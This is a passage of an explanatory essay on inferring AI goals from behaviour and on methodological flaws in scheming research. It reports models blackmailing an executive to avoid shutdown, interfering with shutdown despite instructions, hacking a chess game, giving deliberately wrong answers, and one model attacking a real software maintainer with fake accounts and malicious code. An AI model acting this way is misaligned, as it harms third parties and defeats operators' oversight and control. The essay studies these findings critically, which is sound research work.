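Suppose the robot now chooses between a tile near the door and a tile far from it, and always goes to whichever is lit. In 90 of 100 runs, the lamp hangs over the near tile. An observer who records only distance from the door gives the near tile a feature of 1 and the far tile a feature of 0. The best fit makes the predicted share of near choices equal the observed share, 90%. This requires exp(βw) = 9, so βw is about 2.2. The fitted model describes a robot that wants to be near the door and makes a mistake in one run out of ten, although the real robot never made a mistake.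 Another 1,000 runs under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise. If someone hung the lamp permanently over the far tile, the fitted model would still predict the near tile 90% of the time, but the robot would never go there.

A low β can thus indicate that a feature is missing, but an observer may just as easily attribute it to clumsiness. The noisy-choice model also handles repeated mistakes badly, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). It assumes that errors are random and that serious ones are rare, whereas people err in systematic ways. A robot whose camera cannot see the leftmost tile would appear to dislike that tile unless the observer knew about the camera.

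### Any goal fits if the planner is free

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer about an agent's goals without assuming anything about how competent the agent is. They had in mind AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to an observer watching an AI. They split a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which represents everything that turns the reward into actions, including skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. They also assumed that the observer knows the entire policy, so watching for longer could not help.

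Any reward function fits any policy π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. If a chess program plays brilliantly, one can say that it wants to win and plans well, or that it wants to lose and consistently chooses moves that work against that goal. If an assistant tried to serve such an agent without knowing which reward function was right, then whatever it did, it would fall short under some reward function by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

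Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help enough, even though a planner that gets everything backwards sounds contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by program length, in a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They then describe three degenerate pairs that fit the policy perfectly but explain nothing. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that carries out the policy. The second gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts of the second, so the agent gets −1 for following the policy and the planner chooses the smallest immediate reward.

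All three are close to being as simple as possible. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it with a few more lines of code. A similar trick reverses any other explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

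−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their example is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person gives different answers on different occasions.

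The claim that a reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A reasonable pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. A table listing a chess program's move in every position would be enormous, while "search ahead and try to win" is short. The reasonable pair may well be the shortest description of the program's play, in which case the degenerate pairs are slightly longer, because they have to contain that description. Neither the proof about opposite rewards nor the proof that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any other depends on the conjecture.

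How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do. All the pairs produce the same policy, so an observer who knew the whole policy could predict the chess program's moves with any of them. Their predictions can differ once someone changes the planner or the reward function. If engineers give the program more time to search, "it wants to win and plans well" implies that it will win more often, while "it has no goal and follows a fixed policy" does not. The reversed pair also gives the right prediction here, provided the observer expects the planner to get better at reaching the outcome its reward function ranks lowest. The reversed pair becomes dangerous if someone gives its reward function to another system to maximise, because that system would try to lose.

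Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that they cannot deduce from observation. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Excluding only the three degenerate pairs would not be enough, because close variants would remain, such as a planner that ignores the reward in all situations but one. This conclusion holds even without the conjecture. The assumptions need more defence for AI agents than for people. We can usually tell when a friend has made an arithmetic mistake, but it is often unclear whether a language model that stops halfway through a task has failed or is pursuing something else.

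### What an observer gains by changing the environment

Much more of a goal can be inferred if one assumes that the agent plans perfectly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons why an observer might still fail to identify such an agent's reward function. First, some reward functions differ only in notation, since adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what the agent should do. Second, some reward functions lead to different behaviour, but not in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

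Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show that y has some value. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which also gives a measure of their relative value.

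They then proved that an observer who can make any action lead to any state can recover the whole reward function, apart from the differences of notation. To find the best state, the observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, such as staying in one for ever or moving to another for good. Many such choices fit into one experiment, and each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best.

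With 100 states, each stage of halving takes about seven experiments, so around 21 are enough to find every reward to within 0.01 of the full scale. Amin and Singh also tested a more realistic observer, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Every method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes, each designed to rule out as many reward functions as possible, worked much better.

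The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment, so it must understand how each new one works. Its reward must depend only on the state and stay the same when the environment changes. The observer must know the complete list of states, be free to set any probabilities of moving between them, and see what the agent would do in each. Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

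Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, which fixes the planner in advance, so their result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's. Their theorem also takes the observer's vocabulary of states as given. Suppose the observer's list has a single state, "an operator has ordered a shutdown", for both tests and real orders, but the model treats the two differently. Then no reward function over the observer's states describes the model, and the theorem does not apply. If every experiment looked like a test, the procedure would not reveal this. It would still return a precise value for each state, including a high one for compliance.

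### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Auditors usually want to know what an agent will do in environments where they have not tested it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can predict this from behaviour alone, even if the observer already knows what the agent values. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model implies is best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, which lies between 0 and 1, but does not know what the agent believes about other environments.

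Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants patients to recover. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. B cures all of them and A cures half. Among the other patients, each treatment cures a third. Doctors now consider using the AI for people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the level those 40% had.

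The observer can't be sure that the AI will pick B, even though B seems the obvious choice. For every hundred new patients, B cures 20 more than A among the 40%, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure, so the AI could believe that they raise or lower B's advantage by as much as 0.6. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could therefore lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that match all the data. In one, B would cure 80% of the new patients and A 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A 80%.

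For a simple change like this, the observer can rule out A only if B's known advantage is larger than the share of unfamiliar cases. If 80% of the original patients had had the relevant blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, B's known advantage would have been 0.4 and the unfamiliar share 0.2, so the observer could have predicted B with certainty. Bellot and colleagues proved that such conditions are exact for interventions that set a variable to a known value, meaning that whenever the condition fails, some possible beliefs would lead the agent to choose differently.

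Other changes let the observer infer even less. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, and so does knowing which causes are absent. But the observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether the AI regards its decisions as fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because any behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense.

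These limits describe the worst case, and an agent with ordinary medical beliefs would be more predictable. They also depend on the observer knowing the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues relaxed this assumption by supposing that the AI pursues its own idea of health while the observer records only a medical marker. If the AI's idea agrees with the marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. Without any assumption about how the two are related, it falls to −1, its value before any observation. An observer who has recorded the wrong outcome therefore learns nothing about the agent's choices in the new environment, unless they have independent reason to think that this outcome tracks the right one.

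### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Instead of asking which goal an agent has, one can ask how strongly its behaviour points to a given goal. MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a measure of this kind. They use the noisy-choice model to predict an agent's actions from a proposed goal, choose the β that predicts best, and compare the result with random guessing:

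score = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1 / number of available actions)].

For an agent that makes several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision. In one example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or its right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, about −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

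Unlike the weights in inverse reinforcement learning, this score does not change when all the values are doubled, because β adjusts. Reversing the goal does not change it either, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from cheese therefore scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident, and mention that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance.

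If the observer does not know the goal, a computer can search all the goals that depend on some chosen variables and report the highest score. That score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If they include the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because one can credit it with wanting to do exactly what it does. Dennett's example of a lectern that supposedly wanted to stay where it was raised the same difficulty. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score does not show that the agent has no goal.

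One experiment shows how a computer can select a narrower goal than the intended one. Researchers calculated optimal policies for an agent that had to reach a goal region on a small grid without stepping off a cliff, and enlarged the region from one square to several. As the task got easier, the score for the true reward function fell, because an agent could succeed in more ways. The score for the best goal the computer could find stayed high. The optimal agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward function did.

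A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 centimetres, and the model's abilities would allow 17. If it builds towers of 16, it scores 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds as well as it can.

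The hard part is finding out what a model can do. Everitt and colleagues gave each model noisy measurements of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall and told it that it could measure them any number of times. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made 10,000 towers with errors of that size, always picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. They split other tasks in the same way, into parts such as thinking of possible arrangements, comparing them and building the chosen one.

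Eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information, and they often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a real property of the models.

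This method gathers separate evidence about the planner, which is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. It still assumes that models perform as well as they can on the small tasks. A model that performed below its ability there would appear less able than it is, and its score on the main task would be too high. Everitt and colleagues note that a score above 1 would reveal this error, but a smaller error could go unnoticed. Their list of abilities is also a vocabulary, and it may omit an ability that the main task requires. For example, a model may measure and build well but be bad at switching between the two. If no small task tests switching, the shortfall will look like a lack of effort. The researchers tested one such explanation, that performance declines as the conversation gets longer, and found that it did not account for their results.

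### Do these measures describe the agent?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. Some of their objections rest on odd cases like the maze without cheese. In another, a stone supposedly craves cheese but can't move, so staying put is the best it can do. In a third, a mouse ends up in the same black hole whichever way it turns, so wandering at random is a perfect strategy for reaching it.

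These cases are weaker objections than they seem. The stone and the mouse both score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which is right if the score measures evidence, because nothing they do could be evidence for or against the goal. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, the numerator and denominator are both 0, so the score is undefined, which is arguably a better answer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think that adjusting for ability could deal with both cases. The black hole case does show how much the score depends on what the observer records. If the observer also records which way the mouse turned, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for the goal of turning left.

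Their objection about granularity is stronger. They ask how one could tell whether a tennis player aims to win the match or to win it within a certain number of minutes. An observer can often find out by arranging a case where the two goals would lead to different behaviour, such as a match in which playing faster would be riskier. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no general procedure exists, since the observer has to think of each extra condition before testing it.

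MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure scores a means at least as high as an end if the agent's actions affect the end only through that means. For example, if a mouse's movements affect its later hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for getting cheese will be at least as high as its score for any goal concerning hunger. An observer who picks the highest score may therefore mistake a means for the agent's final goal. Calculating more scores from the same behaviour could not correct this mistake, but the observer could correct it by offering the mouse a different food.

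Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that most of these methods assume a single agent. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for studying AI agents that work in groups, but it doesn't show that the mice lack measurable goals. An experimenter could replace one mouse with a robot that follows a known rule and measure the other in the usual way, although this would miss any goals it pursues only against an opponent that adapts.

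Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. The first half of this is right, and MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe their score as evidence relative to a set of variables. But that doesn't make the result a matter of opinion, because once an observer has fixed the variables, the environment and the baseline, whether the mouse scores 0.19 or 0.69 depends on the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only where appropriate.

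They would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence without attributing goals to them. But observers of a simulation also need a vocabulary. Everitt and colleagues considered counting how often a model measures the same block as a sign of persistence, but noted that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. Ten measurements in a row could therefore reflect either determination or a loop.

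## How can an experiment confirm the goal its designers expected?

An experimenter can create the informative situations that an observer has to wait for. But experimenters also have to choose words when they design the scenario, limit the actions available to the agent, sort its behaviour into categories, and decide which other explanations to test.

Suppose an experimenter suspects that the warehouse robot protects its power supply. To test this, the experimenter puts the robot, with its battery low, in a room where it can stop on only two tiles, one with a charger and one beside a loud alarm. A run counts as "seeks power" if the robot touches the charger tile at any moment. It does so in 90 of 100 runs, far more than the 50 expected from random choice, so the hypothesis seems to have passed a demanding test.

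A robot that avoids noise could have produced the same result, and so could one that rolled over the tile on its way to a door behind the charger. With only two places to stop, the robot could not show that it preferred a third. The experimenter didn't cheat, and each choice would seem natural to someone already thinking about power. Together, though, the choices meant that very little the robot did could count against the hypothesis.

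### What went wrong in ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems, found similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want an AI system to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

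The chimpanzee Washoe learned to use 132 signs in her first few years of training. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine signs to express new meanings. But the record would be the same if she had signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, initially hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. After watching the videos for many hours, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs. One 16-sign "sentence" contained only five different signs, in a jumbled request for an orange.

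Something similar had happened early in the twentieth century with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him with a breath when the hoof taps reached the right number. In both cases the observers' notes listed the animal's answers but not the human behaviour that prompted them, which Terrace could find because he had film.

He also supplied a null hypothesis, a more ordinary explanation that researchers have to rule out before a result supports the exciting one. The chimpanzees may have learned that making lots of signs got them food or tickling sooner. Earlier researchers had not compared their own explanation with one like this, so they counted almost any apt sign as evidence of language. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

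Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits because AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, become more capable every few months. They also credit AI researchers with high standards for sharing data and code, which lets others re-examine a published experiment as Terrace re-examined his films.

### Scenarios that leave few ways out

In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, models with access to a fictional company's emails learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by the experimenters' own account, the scenario put the models under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching their goal. The models could still have accepted failure, so the result refutes the claim that they would never blackmail anyone. But it provides little evidence of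 how often they would do so with an ordinary range of options.

Anthropic's researchers tested one rival explanation, that the models were only pursuing the goal they had been given. They removed that goal and any conflict between the model and the company except the plan to replace the model, and most models still resorted to blackmail. The researchers could not tell how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the setup.

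Other studies lacked a comparison of this kind. In an early experiment on sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that one would expect this result if models tend to follow instructions, which is a much less alarming hypothesis.

Many scheming experiments give a model two conflicting goals. In the shutdown studies, for example, a model has to finish a set of problems and also let its computer shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same structure with a harmless story. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, then learns that dessert B is better, and wavers. They argue that this result would be formally equivalent to many findings about scheming, though nobody would see it as a threat to humanity.

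One could test this by writing a dessert version and a shutdown version of the same conflict and counting how often a model neglects the later instruction in each. If it does so in 30% of runs in both versions, "neglects the later of two conflicting instructions" predicts its behaviour as well as a description that mentions shutdown. If the figures are 30% for dessert and 60% for shutdown, something about shutdown matters. An experimenter who runs only the shutdown version cannot tell these cases apart. Even if the figures are equal, a model that ignores three in ten shutdown instructions is a serious problem for an operator who needs to stop it.

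### Labels that already contain the conclusion

Outcome coding, the rule for sorting raw behaviour into categories such as "complied" and "resisted", can decide a result before anyone counts the outcomes. One study measured how often AI agents hacked the game when playing chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. For DeepSeek's R1 the figure was 8%. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that an agent might be trying to confuse its opponent, so an agent that was only playing badly could be recorded as hacking.

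Researchers often have an AI judge do the sorting with a written rubric. In the audit described in the first section, for example, the judge graded how fully a model had carried out a misaligned behaviour. If the judge can return only a grade from 1 to 10, it has to place a model that misread its instructions on the same scale as one that defied them, and the average grade will hide the difference.

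"Deceptive" is an especially hard category to apply. In a paper on tools for detecting deception in AI systems, Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. Calling a statement deceptive in this sense implies that the model believed it was false and made it for its effect on the listener, but a transcript shows only the statement. If researchers label 40 of 100 statements deceptive and then conclude that the model has a tendency to deceive, their conclusion rests on beliefs and goals they assumed when they applied the labels.

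A false impression can also arise without any such goal. Smith and colleagues give the examples of a stick insect, whose body misleads predators whatever it does, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, relies on an expectation about what the opponent will think. A single whine is not enough to tell which description fits the dog, but one way to find out is to see whether it changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical.

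Smith and colleagues' examples from language models show how easily a label can be wrong. MASK, a test of honesty in AI models, includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent answering the president's questions about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and unwavering expression as if writing a novel. Under MASK's rules, this answer is dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to mislead anybody. When they showed Gemini such prompts and asked who had probably written them, it often named an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were.

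They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini then insisted that it was Qwen, and only strong evidence or unusually forceful prompts changed its answer. But it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop role-playing. So its false statements in MASK seem to be part of a performance, while its claim to be Qwen may reflect what it takes to be true after reading its instructions. A coder who compares each statement with the facts would label both as lies.

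In another case, a user told Google's smaller model Gemma that a correct answer would help a harmful project, and demanded a single letter as the answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. If every deliberately wrong answer counts as deception, this one does too, even though Gemma disclosed what it was doing. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the format instruction, but they allow that it may have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation.

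Coding can also miss deception. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If it contains a plan to mislead someone, the label "deceptive" is fairly safe. But if researchers require such a plan before they use that label, they will label a model honest when it deceives without writing down a plan, and any detector they test on those labels will seem better than it is.

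### The shutdown studies

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems, each of which the model requested with a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down. In the initial experiments, o3 interfered with the shutdown and carried on in 79 of 100 runs.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's later work, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates differed greatly between models and changed with the wording. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message, although developers generally intend models to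 obey the system prompt more reliably.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they weren't instructed to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the experimenters said that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they added that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

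A team at Google DeepMind built a similar environment to find out why models behaved this way, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the shutdown notice, the model immediately made the request that would trigger the shutdown in only 7% of episodes. When the team warned it in the instructions that such a notice might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84%. When the team then told it that allowing shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that it should keep requesting problems, it complied in every episode.

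These percentages are not comparable with Palisade's because the two teams classified the same actions differently. The Google DeepMind team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, while Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model succeeded in answering further problems.

| What the model does after the notice | Google DeepMind's category | Palisade's category |
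|---|---|---|
| Requests the next problem at once | Complied | Did not resist |
| Saves its answers, then requests the next problem | Did not comply | Did not resist |
| Stops working and issues no more commands | Did not comply | Did not resist |
| Interferes with the shutdown but fails | Did not comply | Did not resist |
| Interferes with the shutdown and answers more problems | Did not comply | Resisted |

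In Palisade's early tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown every time. In Google DeepMind's version, it did not comply in 16% of episodes. The environments differed in some details, but a gap like this could come solely from how episodes were classified. Some of the 16% involved real attempts to interfere, while in others the model only looked around the computer's files. The initial 93% non-compliance rate likewise included many attempts to hand in answers early or save them, so a headline that 93% of models' decisions "resisted shutdown" would have been badly misleading.

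The strict rule also flagged some models that were apparently trying to obey. The Google DeepMind team noticed that Gemini sometimes issued no command because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, so the final instructions told it to keep requesting problems. This revision changed both the priority of the instructions and the explanation of how to comply, so the rise from 84% to 100% doesn't show how much each change contributed.

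The team had better evidence against a drive to survive. Under the clear instructions, Gemini still complied in all 1,000 episodes when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Under the original, unclear instructions, it complied every time if the shutdown order came after it had handed in its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results across 500 episodes each. A model that valued staying in operation for its own sake should have resisted in at least some of these cases, while a model trying to finish its task had no reason to resist once the task was over.

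But Palisade found that models often still resisted under prompts it had written to remove the ambiguity. The Google DeepMind team tried those prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's prompts, at least under the stricter coding rule. Palisade also found that models resisted more when warned they would "never run again", although it thought the models had probably recognised such an unlikely situation as fiction. The two teams' warnings about permanent loss seemed to have opposite effects, but Google DeepMind combined its warning with much clearer instructions.

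The Google DeepMind team also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the model's written reasoning, and checked a sample by hand. Under the original instructions, the model raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of non-compliant episodes. With the advance warning, this share rose to 89%, but there were far fewer non-compliant episodes, so the number in which the model raised the possibility fell from about 310 to about 140. These figures support the idea that the model treated the notice as a puzzle. The support would be stronger if the team had also reported how often the model raised the same possibility when it complied.

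### Facts and words in the shutdown dispute

Some researchers replied that Google DeepMind's explanation does not make the behaviour less worrying. According to the classic argument about shutdown, an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't achieve the goal once it stops running. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is a simple example. On this view, explicit instructions can cover the cases developers think of, but the same reasoning will produce other unwanted behaviour that no instruction covers.

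Defenders of the Google DeepMind interpretation answer that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists shutdown only to complete a task someone has just given it, developers can set limits on the task and tell the model that those limits come first. That would not work with a model that carried its own goal from one conversation to the next.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to call it "self-preservation" when an agent protects itself in order to finish a task. Two people can disagree about that and still predict the same behaviour in every case and agree that the models tested were trying to finish their problems. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper names incomplete tasks as the cause, which is close to the explanation their critics prefer.

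Other parts of the dispute are factual. Experiments could test whether a model resists more stubbornly when it acquired its goal in training than when it was given the goal in a prompt, and whether instructions about shutdown also prevent other harmful shortcuts. In the exchange that followed the Google DeepMind study, people on both sides expected that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not stop the resistance. One of them explained that a model in such a strange situation may not know what the user intends.

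The choice of label still matters because each one suggests a prediction. "Self-preservation" suggests that a model will resist shutdown even after finishing its task, but the three models in the Google DeepMind study never did. "Ambiguous instructions" suggests that clearer wording will solve the problem, but Grok 4 still resisted in two-thirds of trials when the instructions said shutdown should interrupt the task. The description "tries to finish the current task unless an instruction clearly outranks it" fits both results better, though nobody has shown that it applies to these models outside a set of maths problems.

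Thorstad argues that the findings are weak evidence about catastrophic situations because the models faced a single kind of task, nothing they did could cause significant harm, and most of the trouble under clear instructions came from Grok 4. The last point needs qualifying, because his figures come from instructions in the user's message, where models were more obedient. Schlatter and colleagues' abstract reports a rate as high as 97% despite an explicit instruction, well above any rate Thorstad quotes for models with such an instruction, and it refers to "some models" in the plural.

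### "It thought this was only a test"

A real incident gave researchers a chance to test another innocent explanation, that the model thought the situation was fictional. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test. No harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model referred to the people it targeted as "personas". In August, AISI's researchers were still unsure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

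If the model attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made it stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* with replays in a simulated environment. During long tasks, software periodically summarizes a model's earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

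With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in every replay. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. So the information about the target changed the model's answers but not its conduct, and an explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack. Five other models also often attacked in replays where, if asked, they said that this would harm real people.

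This is strong evidence against the simple version of the innocent explanation, but it does not show that Mythos 5 knew it was harming someone as it attacked. A direct question prompts a model to consider something it may otherwise ignore. In the replays where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The replays were also simulations, and Mythos 5 may have treated some of the added statements as part of the exercise.

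One could always defend the explanation by saying that the model took every sign of reality as part of a more convincing test, but the explanation would then offer no reassurance. If no evidence available in practice can convince a model that its target is real, it will behave just as badly when the target is real, as it did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

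The investigators propose that Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that allowed it to continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of the sort used with AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file was not evidence either way. The investigators listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and counted them in several models' answers. Mythos 5 made the most of these arguments, and every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

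That last pattern may partly reflect the coding. The investigators knew that the maintainer was real, and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. Judges who did not know the answer would be a better check. The difference between models is harder to explain this way, because the investigators applied the same list to all of them. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

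The explanation that the model thought it was in a test is more plausible for some other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The people running the test had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. They had therefore given Claude the false belief that this explanation requires. The replays of the July incident give a reason to ask separately whether a model would have stopped after learning the truth.

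Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. One would therefore expect their rates to diverge if the obstacles disappeared.

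Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to identify the challenge as a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have stopped attacking outsiders in general, or only when they suspect a test. The investigators could not tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

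### Mistaking a real goal for confusion

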